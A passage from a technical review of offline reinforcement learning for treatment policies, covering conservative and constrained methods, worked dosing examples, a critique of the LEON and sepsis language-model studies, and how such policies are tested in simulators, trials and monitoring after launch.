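If the high dose in the dosing example really saved 90% of patients, its score would still be 0.751 in a hospital where 18 of 20 survived. With α = 0.005, about 88% of hospitals would miss the improvement, compared with 61% under a penalty of two standard errors.

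More records don't raise the high dose's conservative score if the proportions and α stay the same. Suppose the hospital had 192,000 records, including 2,000 high-dose patients of whom 1,800 survived. The standard error would be 0.7 points, so a penalty of two standard errors would lower the high dose's score to 0.887, and the hospital would choose it. The conservative score would still be 0.751. In theory, a smaller α is enough to give a lower bound as records accumulate, but the analyst has to reduce α.

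The bias towards common treatments does the most harm when those treatments are poor. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) describes this problem for conservative Q-learning in diabetes and sepsis, and resamples the training records to give rare actions more influence. Resampling can also undo the protection. In the dosing example, sampling each high-dose patient ten times as often would raise that dose's score to 0.89, and the hospital would again choose it.

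Another response is to rely less on estimates. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) compute each target from the rewards of several recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimated values closer to those of the behaviour policy. They report that this reduces excessive pessimism and gives consistently better results than single-step methods, but they tested it on simulated control tasks, not on patients.

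Confounding can distort the scores of common treatments, and the penalty does little to correct this. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, a vasopressor wrongly appeared to lower survival from 82% to 66%. With α = 0.005, the penalty moves both scores by less than a tenth of a point. A larger weight would bring them closer together, but no weight would put the drug ahead, because half the patients received it and half did not.

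### Choosing the weight

The right weight depends on the scale of the outcome, as it does with an uncertainty penalty. When survival is scored from 0 to 1, the three doses share the downward push almost equally. If the hospital scored it from 0 to 100, the high dose would initially receive more than 99.9% of the push because of its observed lead of 8 points.

Trabucco and colleagues avoid part of this problem by putting all outcomes on a common scale and limiting how far the average prediction for the designs found by the search can exceed the average prediction for the recorded designs. The program then adjusts α to stay within that limit. One limit worked for all their continuous tasks and another for all their discrete tasks. But they could compare limits using the true values of the resulting designs, which a hospital would not have. The sharpness measure from 2024 also needs careful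 settings, because unsuitable ones make every model count as equally sensitive. Dao and colleagues propose a way to choose these settings from the records alone, and this gave the same settings as tuning against the true values.

DeepVent uses a weight of 0.1, chosen by a grid search over five values between 0.05 and 2. A hospital that used off-policy scores to choose its weight would run the same risk as with an uncertainty penalty.

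Checking how the choice of treatment changes with the weight α is less informative here than it was for that penalty, because as α grows, the ranking comes to depend only on how often doctors gave each treatment. In the dosing example, the standard dose is chosen at every weight above about 0.0025. This is limited support for the standard dose, because it would be chosen at high weights even if it were the worst of the three.

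## Limiting the choice to treatments the records support

A hospital can also, without changing its outcome predictor, limit the program's search to treatments that doctors have given often enough to similar patients, or to policies that stay close to what doctors did.

### A minimum frequency

The simplest restriction is a threshold on the behaviour policy. As before, b(a | x) is the share of patients like x who received treatment a. With a 5% minimum, the policy is:

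π(x) = the treatment with the largest f̂(x, a) among those with b(a | x) ≥ 0.05

In the dosing example, 21% of patients received the low dose, 78% the standard dose and 1% the high dose. The threshold removes the high dose, and the hospital gives everyone the standard dose. Outcomes do not affect which treatments are allowed, so no hospital would switch to the high dose, however lucky its results there. With a penalty of two standard errors, one hospital in 50 still switched, and with conservative training about one in 400 did.

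But if the high dose really saved 90% of patients, every hospital would miss the improvement, whereas 61% of hospitals would miss it under the penalty and 88% under conservative training. As with conservative training, more records would not help, because the high dose would still make up 1% of them.

A minimum number of patients avoids this problem, because precision depends on the number of patients, not their share. A minimum of 100 would exclude the high dose at 20 patients and allow it at 2,000. A minimum of five, like the one the AI Clinician's developers used, would be too low to exclude the high dose at 20 patients. A minimum share of 1% would also allow it, since 20 of 1,920 is just above 1%.

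Broader treatment categories also put more patients in each option. Li and colleagues deliberately kept their colitis model small, with three grades of herbal treatment. If the hospital merged the standard and high doses into "standard or higher", the merged category would have 1,520 patients and an observed survival rate of 82.1%. Chance outcomes among the 20 high-dose patients would hardly affect that rate, but the policy would no longer specify which of the two doses to give.

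### Restrictions for sequences of decisions

When there are several decisions, the restriction has to apply when computing the Q-learning targets as well as when making the final recommendations, because an overrated rare treatment can otherwise inflate the targets for earlier decisions.

#### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Batch-constrained Q-learning, the remedy that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed for extrapolation error, restricts the maximum in the target. A later version for a fixed list of treatments keeps only those whose share of the records is at least a fraction κ of the most common treatment's share:

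target = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over treatments with b(a′ | s′) ≥ κ × the largest share in s′)

The same restriction applies to the final choice. With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with κ = 1 the policy always picks the treatment doctors chose most often. A relative threshold always leaves at least one option. If doctors chose evenly among 25 drug combinations, each would have a 4% share, and the relative threshold would keep all of them, whereas a 5% minimum would leave none.

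A common setting is κ = 0.3. In the dosing example this removes the low dose as well as the high one, because 400 patients is only 27% of 1,500. The hospital ends up with the right dose, but the predictor has no influence on the choice.

Continuous doses can't be listed with a share for each, so the original version trains a network to generate doses that doctors might have given in the same state. A second network adjusts these doses slightly, and the program picks the one with the highest Q.

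#### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine proposed implicit Q-learning in 2021. It restricts training to treatments that appear in the records, so no target ever depends on the score of an unrecorded one. The method fits a separate value V(s) for each state, using only the recorded decisions, by minimising:

average of w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below

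The target for Q is then r + γ × V(s′). With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of Q over the doctors' decisions. A higher τ gives more weight to the better decisions, and V approaches the largest Q among recorded treatments as τ approaches 1.

If we use the observed survival rates as the scores in the dosing example, V is 0.815 at τ = 0.5, 0.819 at τ = 0.8 and 0.858 at τ = 0.99. The lucky high-dose patients barely affect V at moderate values of τ because there are few of them. Ordinary Q-learning would use the largest observed survival rate, 0.90.

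The method turns the scores into a policy by imitating the recorded decisions, giving more weight to those with a high Q. It has no decisions to imitate for a treatment that no doctor gave. If an analyst instead picks the treatment with the largest Q from all treatments, the problem returns, because the network also scores treatments that were never in its training data.

#### Safe improvement over a baseline

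Another family of methods starts from a baseline policy, usually the doctors' own, and changes it only where the data are plentiful. In a version that Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published in 2019, the analyst sets a minimum number of records for each combination of state and treatment. If a combination falls below the minimum, the new policy must give that treatment in that state exactly as often as the baseline did. It can divide the remaining probability freely among the treatments that meet the minimum.

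With a minimum of 100 in the dosing example, 1% of patients still get the high dose, as when doctors chose, and the other 99% get the standard dose. True survival rises from 81.5% to 81.9%, slightly less than the 82% the hospital would reach by dropping the high dose. Rare treatments are kept because no one can tell from the records whether doctors were wrong to give them. It has been proved that, with high probability, any shortfall from the baseline under the new policy stays within a margin that shrinks as the minimum rises.

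### Penalising distance from the doctors' choices

Instead of excluding treatments, an analyst can subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the behaviour policy. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance, the search maximises:

V̂(π) − β × (average KL divergence of π from b)

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each treatment with a probability proportional to:

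b(a | x) × exp(f̂(x, a) / β)

The weighted imitation in implicit Q-learning produces a policy of the same form. The table shows the result in the dosing example for four penalty weights.

| β | Patients given the high dose | Predicted survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.817 | 0.815 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.821 | 0.813 |
| 0.02 | 41% | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.898 | 0.742 |

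A strong penalty keeps survival close to the 81.5% under current care by limiting how far the policy moves, but no penalty weight raises it above that by even a hundredth of a point. Some patients move from the low dose to the standard dose, which helps. But the policy still favours the high dose, which has the best prediction, so the high dose's share grows by a larger factor than the standard dose's, and this cancels the benefit.

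The penalty can also measure distance from a reweighted version of the records. *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) gives more weight to designs with better outcomes. The method is meant to produce a varied set of designs for problems such as drug discovery. It would change little in the dosing example. Even if the reference contained only the patients who survived, the high dose's share would rise from 1.04% to 1.15%.

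### The source critic

Probabilities are hard to compare when a treatment is a combination of many drugs, because most combinations may never occur twice. A source critic instead measures how far a set of proposed treatments is from the recorded ones. It is a neural network, separate from the outcome predictor, that learns to score recorded treatments high and proposed ones low. The technique comes from image generation, where a similar critic learns to tell real pictures from artificial ones.

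The distance here is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement needed to turn one set of treatments into the other. If the three doses are numbered 1, 2 and 3, switching from the doctors' mix to the standard dose for everyone would move patients by 0.22 steps on average. Switching to the high dose for everyone would move them by 1.20 steps on average.

Calculating this distance directly is slow for large sets, but a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives an equivalent form:

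W = the largest possible value of (average of c(a) over recorded treatments − average of c(a) over proposed treatments)

The maximum is over all functions c that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The source critic is a neural network trained to approximate the best such function. For example, when every proposal is the high dose, the best critic is c(a) = −a, and the difference between the averages is −1.80 − (−3) = 1.20.

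The search then maximises the average prediction while keeping W below a limit W₀. With a limit of 0.5 in the dosing example, the best-scoring policy leaves the low-dose patients on their current dose and moves half of all patients from the standard dose to the high dose. Predicted survival is 85.5% and true survival is 77.5%. The plug-in policy loses 7.5 points, and the limit roughly halves that loss. A tighter limit would reduce it further, but the search would still use all the movement allowed to put patients on the high dose, because that raises the prediction most per step.

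#### Adjusting the weight during the search

A program can enforce the limit by adding the critic's score to the prediction:

score(x, a) = f̂(x, a) + λ × c(a)

The weight λ does not have to be fixed in advance. After each batch of proposals, the program measures the distance and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured distance − W₀)

The step size η is a small positive number. With η = 0.1 and W₀ = 1, a measured distance of 1.5 raises λ by 0.05 and a distance of 0.6 lowers it by 0.04. Proposals unlike the records therefore increase the critic's weight in the next round, while proposals close to the records reduce it, so the search is less restricted.

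The critic's score measures only what separates the current proposals from the records, so the critic has to be retrained as the proposals change. The score is not a fixed measure of how common a treatment is. For example, the critic c(a) = −a scores the low dose above the standard dose, although almost four times as many patients received the standard dose.

#### What the distance bounds

The reason for limiting the distance is a theorem that Yao and colleagues prove. It resembles the earlier bound for distance from the nearest records, with L\* and L̂ again limiting how fast the true outcome and the prediction can change, and ε now the average error on the recorded treatments:

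average error on the proposed treatments ≤ ε + (L̂ + L\*) × W

Nobody knows L\* for patients here either, and the theorem treats the outcome as a function of the treatment alone.

The critic's only input is the treatment, so it cannot detect an unfamiliar pairing of treatment and patient. Suppose doctors always give drug A to younger patients and drug B to older ones, and the two groups are equally large. A policy that swaps the drugs produces the same mix of treatments, so the distance is zero, even though the records contain no patient treated as the policy recommends. Yao and colleagues say the design protects privacy, because the critic needs no data on past patients beyond their treatments. But it also means the critic can miss unfamiliar pairings in their own setting, where the aim is to treat patients who differ from those in the training data.

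### LEON

Yao and colleagues combine the source critic with a language model in a method called LEON. The language model first uses sources such as medical textbooks and databases of genes and drugs to write a summary of what is relevant to the patient. It then proposes 32 treatments at a time. The program scores them and returns the scores to the language model, which comments on them and proposes another batch. This continues until the program has scored 2,048 treatments for the patient, and LEON then recommends one.

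A second constraint limits the entropy of the proposals. The program sorts the treatments into groups of similar ones and calculates:

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of proposals in each group. If all 32 proposals fall into one group, H is 0. If they are spread evenly over eight groups, H is 2.08. Yao and colleagues take low entropy as a sign that the language model is certain. The program estimates how strongly each batch concentrates on the better-scoring groups and multiplies the scores by that estimate, so scattered proposals count for less.

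Consistency can also come from a repeated mistake. In one warfarin case, the language model's summary was wrong about a patient's genetic variant, which generally calls for a higher dose than a related variant, not a lower one. The recommended dose was further from the target than average (an error of 2.32, compared with 1.36).

#### Five tasks

Yao and colleagues tested LEON on five tasks, with 100 patients in each. In every task, the patients differed from those used to train the predictor:

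- **Warfarin:** choosing a weekly dose of this blood thinner for non-white patients, with a predictor trained on white patients.
- **HIV:** choosing among 16 drugs for patients from 2009 to 2020, with a predictor trained on earlier patients.
- **Breast cancer:** choosing surgery, radiotherapy and drugs for patients aged 65 or over, with a predictor trained on younger ones.
- **Lung cancer:** the same choices for patients who went a shorter time before needing another treatment or dying, with a predictor trained on those who went longer.
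- **Adverse drug reaction:** predicting how severe a reaction a patient had to one drug, with a predictor trained on patients who took a similar drug.

The table compares LEON with the best of eight other optimisers, with the treatments doctors prescribed, and with the average or most common treatment in the training data. Lower scores are better for warfarin, HIV and adverse reactions, and higher scores are better for the cancers.

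| Task | LEON | Best other optimiser | Doctors' treatment | Average or most common treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin (dose error, mg per week) | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.68 | 3.46 |
| HIV (viral load) | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Breast cancer (months) | 72.43 | 69.90 | 29.65 | 25.95 |
| Lung cancer (months) | 32.71 | 29.29 | 21.10 | 20.13 |
| Adverse reaction (prediction loss) | 12.4 | 20.0 | – | 1.41 |

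LEON ranks first or joint first in four of the five tasks and second in the other, for an average rank of 1.2, but some of these results are much more convincing than others. Lung cancer is the only treatment task where LEON has a clear lead, at 3.4 months with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.7. On warfarin, it ties with a standard optimiser. Its leads on HIV and breast cancer are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 0.04 for HIV and between 2 and 3 months for breast cancer.

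In the adverse reaction task, LEON did much worse than a method that predicts the same average value for every patient. Yao and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, meaning that some levels of severity were much more common than others. The task doesn't involve choosing a treatment, so the result is little evidence of how well LEON chooses treatments.

#### A learned model as the truth

In the HIV and cancer tasks, the "true" outcomes come from a second predictor, fitted to the patients for whom LEON was choosing treatments. Like any predictor used for evaluation, it can share the first one's systematic errors. In both cancer tasks, the two are even the same type of model, boosted decision trees.

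The predicted gains are suspiciously large. According to the second model, LEON would extend the time before another treatment or death from 30 months to 72 in breast cancer, and even simple gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the treatment to raise the predicted outcome, would reach 65. Rearranging existing treatments is unlikely to improve on modern cancer care by that much. Confounding may have inflated the predictions. Doctors reserve surgery with curative intent for patients they expect to benefit, so if the recorded cancer stage and test results do not fully identify those patients, both models will overrate surgery for everyone else.

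The warfarin task doesn't have this problem because its target is a published dosing formula. But the score measures how closely doses match that formula, so patients wouldn't necessarily be better off with a method that has a smaller error than the doctors.

#### How much the constraint contributes

Yao and colleagues also applied LEON's constraints to two ordinary optimisers, gradient ascent and Bayesian optimisation, the second of which models the score and picks promising treatments to try next. The constraints improved Bayesian optimisation in three of the five tasks and gradient ascent in one. On warfarin they made both worse, raising the error from about 1.4 to 2.2 for gradient ascent and 2.0 for Bayesian optimisation. Yao and colleagues conclude that LEON depends on prior medical knowledge, which these optimisers lack. LEON's results are therefore weak evidence for the source critic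 itself.

The same comparison lists gradient ascent without the constraints at 73.07 months for breast cancer, but the main results list it at 65.23. If the higher figure is correct, LEON would no longer rank first in that task.

The weight λ rose steadily during the searches. The update rule raises λ only when the measured distance exceeds the limit, so the proposals must have been further from the records than intended for much of the search. Some distance is unavoidable when each patient gets a single recommendation, because one treatment cannot match the whole spread of treatments in the records.

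### Choosing among a language model's proposals for sepsis

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), Pei, Bo and colleagues use a simpler restriction. They trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters to imitate doctors' decisions in the MIMIC-III records, with the usual four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. At each step they draw eight proposals from this model, and a separate network, trained by a form of implicit Q-learning, estimates the long-term value of each.

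That network has two sets of output scores. The program discards proposals on which the two sets disagree strongly, unless this would leave none, and then chooses the remaining proposal with the highest value. Another language model writes an explanation only after the program has chosen, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the choice.

This is best-of-n sampling, so the formula given earlier limits the KL divergence from the imitation model to about 1.2 with eight proposals, however wrong the value estimates are. The probability of each treatment also has an exact formula, which off-policy evaluation needs:

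probability of a = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

F(a) is the total probability, under the imitation model, of treatments ranked no higher than a. F⁻(a) is the same total without a itself.

Suppose the imitation model in the dosing example proposes doses in the same shares as the doctors, and the score is observed survival. With two proposals, 2% of patients get the high dose and 94% get the standard dose. True survival is 81.7%, slightly above current care. With eight proposals, the high dose's share rises to 8% and true survival falls to 81.4%. With 64, the share rises to 49% and survival falls to 78.1%. A few proposals are enough to replace most low doses with the standard dose, but with many, the rare high dose is likely to be proposed and then chosen because it has the highest score.

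#### Results on past patients

Pei and colleagues tested the policy on 500 patients they had set aside. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the policy and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). If we ignore the discount, this difference corresponds to about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 15 per 100 died.

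The records cannot support such a claim. The effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500, and a single patient carried two-thirds of the total weight at the end of the stay. The program capped 47% of the ratios between the policy's and the doctors' probabilities. The confidence interval also leaves out any error in the fitted models. The same method gave a random policy a value of −1.5, which is impossible on this scale.

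Fitted Q evaluation also gave the policy a higher value, 0.685 against 0.567. The doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted Q-functions, so the two results are not independent.

When Pei and colleagues replaced the language model with a small numerical network that also imitated doctors, selection again raised the estimated value, to 0.711 by fitted Q evaluation. The gain therefore does not depend on the language model, as they acknowledge. Restricting the choice to proposed treatments brought the policy closer to the records without reducing its estimated value. When they instead chose the highest-valued of all 25 treatments, the estimate was 0.684, almost the same as with proposals, but the share of capped ratios rose from 47% to 92%.

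The limit on divergence did not bring the policy close enough for a reliable evaluation. The limit applies to the imitation model, not to the records themselves. This model gives every treatment some probability, including treatments that doctors may never have given in a similar state.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues added a stricter limit. They mixed each policy with the doctors' estimated behaviour policy until every treatment was between one-twentieth and 20 times as likely as it was under the doctors. They also required a minimum effective sample size when choosing how much to mix. The estimated gain among 571 patients was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so this analysis found no clear benefit, although it had better overlap than the first. The two results are not directly comparable, because the patients differed and the Beijing policy chose only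 vasopressor doses.

### Limited harm and preserved habits

Staying close to existing practice limits harm even when the predictor is badly wrong. A policy that changes the treatment of one patient in ten cannot lower or raise survival by more than 10 percentage points, so the restriction limits the possible benefit as well as the harm. However, small differences add up when treatment involves many steps. If a policy has a 2% chance of departing from the doctors' choice at each of 18 steps, independently each time, it changes the treatment of about 30% of patients at least once.

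Every method in this section treats common practice as the safer option, whether or not doctors had good reasons for it. A 5% minimum would have replaced the AI Clinician's recommendations with more common treatments in nearly a third of its states. That would have removed many of the least reliable estimates, along with any real improvements that doctors had overlooked.

Combining records from hospitals that prescribe differently can ease this problem. If one hospital in ten routinely gives the high dose, that dose might appear in 10% of the combined records instead of 1%, enough to pass the threshold. But comparing doses then partly means comparing hospitals, which may also differ in their patients, staff and other care.

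The records can be misleading even for a common treatment. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, doctors gave the vasopressor to half the patients, so giving it and withholding it both pass any reasonable threshold. The policy still wrongly withholds the drug from everyone.

Even perfect imitation of the doctors lowers survival in that example. The records assign all the patients the same state, so a policy that copies the recorded frequencies gives the drug to a random half of them. Survival is then 73%, one percentage point lower than under the doctors, who could see which patients were severely ill and gave most of them the drug. Off-policy evaluation would miss this loss and put the imitation policy's value at 74%, because the records can't distinguish its decisions from the doctors'.

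## Testing a policy before and after it reaches patients

Historical records contain only the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose. To learn what happens when a new policy chooses them, researchers have to run it, first on simulated patients and eventually on real ones. Zhao puts this work near the top of an "evidence ladder", proposed in September 2026. Its six rungs are formulating the problem, checking that the data can answer it, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after launch. Zhao wants every study to state the highest rung it has reached. The ladder is one author's scheme, supported by a narrative review rather than a comparison of hospitals that did and did not follow it. But the order makes sense, because the early tests are cheap and put no patients at risk.

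### Simulators

Researchers can test the recommended treatment in a simulator and see what happens, even in states that no recorded patient reached. The check is independent only if the simulator is built from something other than the training records, such as laboratory studies of physiology. If the hospital in the dosing example had a simulator of how the drug damages the kidneys, luck among its 20 high-dose patients would not affect the result. A good simulator would predict survival near 74% at the high dose, and the hospital would drop the policy.

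Such a simulator can expose lucky results, bad extrapolation and confounding in the records, but not problems caused by something its builders left out. If the high dose is dangerous because it interacts with another drug, and the simulator omits that drug, simulating 10,000 patients will give a precise estimate that is still wrong.

The insulin study by Frost and colleagues is a rare case in which researchers could run learned policies and compare the results with a retrospective evaluation. They used 18 of the 30 virtual patients for training, 6 to decide when to stop training and 6 for the final test. The target glucose range was 70 to 180 mg/dL. Each simulated stay lasted up to 48 hours, but ended early if glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600. The simulated clinician could change the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

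The study compared four versions of the records: the original timings, ten-minute steps, two-hour averages and four-hour averages. Conservative and implicit Q-learning performed steadily worse from the first version to the last. Both beat the simulated clinician when trained on the original timings. On the resampled records, only implicit Q-learning with ten-minute steps beat the clinician, and only modestly. Under the imitation policies trained on averaged records, glucose reached one of the extreme limits in almost every simulated stay.

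Fitted Q evaluation was reasonably accurate for the Q-learning policies trained on the original or ten-minute records. It did not reveal the failures caused by averaging, probably because it used the same averaged records as the training and so relied on the same false sequences of cause and effect.

This simulator also produced the training records, and the simulated clinician saw the same measurements as the learning programs. The study therefore isolates the effect of timing. But it contained no hidden severity of illness, so a policy that passed this test could still fail because of confounding in real records.

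### Silent running

In silent running, the program receives live data and stores its recommendations, but clinicians don't see them and patients get their usual care. This tests the policy under working conditions, where measurements may arrive late, in different units, at irregular times or not at all. For example, a blood result filed under 8:00 in the historical records may not reach the ward until 9:30, so a policy that used it in training for an 8:00 decision would have to make that decision without it.

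Silent running also shows how often the policy disagrees with doctors. In the dosing example, the hospital would see within a day that the program recommends the high dose for everyone, while doctors give it to one patient in a hundred. A difference that large should be reason enough to stop and find out why.

It shows much less about whether the policy or the doctors are right. Of the next 1,000 patients, only about ten would get the high dose. There is a 22% chance that nine or ten of them would survive, which would seem to confirm the prediction of 90%. Doctors also still choose the treatments, so any confounding in the old records is in the new ones too.

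### Advice that clinicians may override

At the next stage, clinicians see the recommendations and may reject them. Zhao points out that patients are then treated under a joint policy of program and clinician, which can differ greatly from the program's own. If doctors accepted the high dose for 30% of patients, chosen without regard to prognosis, survival would fall from 81.5% to about 79% instead of 74%.

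Doctors' reasons for overriding the policy can reveal information missing from the data. In the earlier septic shock example, a doctor might reject more drug treatment because surgeons have just drained an abscess, which is a confounder. But comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those whose doctors rejected it is not a fair test of the policy. If doctors accept the high dose mainly for robust patients, those patients will do well at almost any dose.

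Overrides protect patients only if doctors can recognise bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in which physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, received safe or unsafe AI advice, and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar experiment, in which the unsafe advice was designed so that most clinicians would find it inappropriate. The paper acknowledges a harder problem, which is that a policy meant to improve on current care will sometimes recommend something doctors would not have done. They then have to tell a better idea from a harmful one, perhaps without an explanation. The high dose in the example would be hard to judge because doctors do give it occasionally.

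Developers can screen out some dangerous advice before a policy reaches patients. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Zhao argues that a program should block unacceptable treatments rather than penalise them, because a search can still choose a heavily penalised treatment if its predicted benefit is large enough. Neither measure guards against a treatment not yet known to be harmful.

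### Randomised trials

A randomised trial uses chance to decide which patients, or which clinicians, get the policy. The groups then tend to be similar in unrecorded severity, so the trial can expose errors from confounding as well as from luck, extrapolation or a badly chosen model.

The hospital would need about 480 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7.5-point loss from the high dose. Running the trial to the end would lead to an expected 36 extra deaths, so such trials need interim checks and a rule for stopping early. If doctors followed the advice for only 30% of patients, the difference between the groups would shrink, and the trial would need about 4,900 patients in each.

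Small benefits are even harder to confirm. Giving everyone the standard dose would raise survival by half a percentage point, but a trial would need about 94,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of a prediction model. Such a trial gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. No doctor then treats patients in both groups, which matters because advice about one patient could influence how the doctor treats the next. For frequent, low-risk decisions, such as phone reminders, researchers can randomise each decision separately in a micro-randomised trial. Zhao warns that these studies often measure an immediate response rather than a lasting effect on health.

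Even a good trial can miss rare harms, effects that appear after it ends, and problems specific to other hospitals.

### Trials of insulin dosing

Few learned policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found that 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone. Two used simulated trials, and three included a trial in people: one of insulin dosing, one of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and one of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

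The insulin policy went through several of the stages described above. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed it using the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). They fitted a model of how patients' glucose changes and used it to simulate treatment while training the policy. They also trained the policy to imitate doctors. The model's glucose predictions were wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average, a large error for a target range 6.1 mmol/L wide.

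The first tests measured agreement with experts. On 40 past patients, the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Endocrinologists then judged its recommendations at the bedside for 20 patients. A policy that copied the experts perfectly would pass these tests even if the experts were wrong.

The trial had 16 patients. Over five days, their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). But there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the policy. The patients were in hospital to bring their glucose under control, and a competent doctor adjusting their insulin every day would probably have lowered it too.

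Several of the same researchers made the missing comparison in a randomised trial. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals to doses recommended by AI or doses set by senior specialists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time in the AI group and 73.6% in the specialist group. The difference was 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the system passed their test of being no worse than the specialists, but the trial did not show that it was better.

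Physicians reviewed the AI recommendations and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial came close to testing the policy alone. However, the specialists who set the doses in the comparison group were co-authors of the paper, and only the patients were blinded. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia, but seeing no cases among the 75 patients in the AI group is compatible with a true rate as high as 4%.

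Other trials have had similar results. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* includes a 2020 trial by Nimri and colleagues in type 1 diabetes, in which patients were in the target range 50.2% of the time when AI adjusted their doses and 51.6% when physicians did. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) found seven randomised trials in a search up to July 2026. None reported an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but the review describes the evidence as limited by small samples and short follow-up. One trial had six participants, who spent a week on each system. The seven include trials of automated pumps and dose calculators, so not all tested policies learned from past patients' records.

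### Sepsis and vasopressors

Research on sepsis has mostly tested how doctors respond to advice. Besides the two simulation experiments, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect the doses doctors prescribe. These studies can show whether doctors follow a recommendation, but not whether patients benefit.

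The vasopressin rule derived by Kalimouttou and colleagues has not been tested in an outcome trial either. According to CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, no randomised trial has identified the best strategy for starting the drug. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

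The main gap is therefore the lack of trials with survival or long-term complications as the endpoint. The insulin trials measured glucose over days or weeks. Glucose matters to patients, but it is only an intermediate outcome.

### How a policy changes its own data

Once a policy is in use, it determines which treatments appear in the new records, and those records can correct some prediction errors. If the hospital gave 1,000 patients the high dose, about 740 would survive, and a predictor retrained on their records would put survival at 74%. The plug-in policy would then switch to the standard dose, but only after about 75 extra deaths.

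Other errors persist. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, 66% of patients survived with a vasopressor and 82% without it, so the policy withheld the drug from everyone. Of the next 1,000 patients, 700 survive. Retraining on all the records lowers the estimate without the drug to 74%, and with more patients it approaches the true value of 70%. The estimate with the drug stays at 66%, although the true value is 76%, because nobody receives it any more. The policy therefore keeps withholding the drug. Eventually its predictions of survival without the drug are almost exactly right, but survival remains 4 points lower than under the doctors.

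Retraining can also make a risk model worse if the model has no input for treatment. If doctors treat high-risk patients successfully, the new records make those patients look low-risk. A hospital using the retrained model to reserve treatment for high-risk patients would then withdraw treatment from the people it was protecting, as could have happened to patients with asthma under the pneumonia model.

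The radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows how harming patients can make a model look more accurate. Accuracy is often measured by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and that with radiotherapy 60% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group survive six months. A model that ranks patients with slow-growing tumours as more likely to survive has an AUC of 0.55. If the hospital stops treating the fast-growing tumours and survival in that group drops to 30%, the AUC rises to 0.65, even though overall survival falls from 55% to 45%.

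Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model helps patients. If doctors start giving a preventive drug to people at high risk, and their rate of heart attacks drops from 20% to 12% while everyone else's stays at 10%, the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.53. If a hospital then withdrew the model because of its lower accuracy, heart attacks would rise again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUC mean harm and which mean benefit, but their proofs rely on simplifying assumptions. They also criticise the American and European regulatory guidance they examined for focusing mainly on monitoring predictive performance.

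### Monitoring and withdrawal

A hospital needs to record what the program recommended, what the clinician ordered and what the patient received, because a drug that was ordered may not have been given. It also needs to record the predicted and actual outcomes, the model version and the reason for any override. Zhao says it should also track changes in the mix of treatments, in data quality and in results for different groups of patients. If doctors start accepting the program's advice more often, the hospital needs to investigate, because they may be getting used to the program and checking its advice less carefully.

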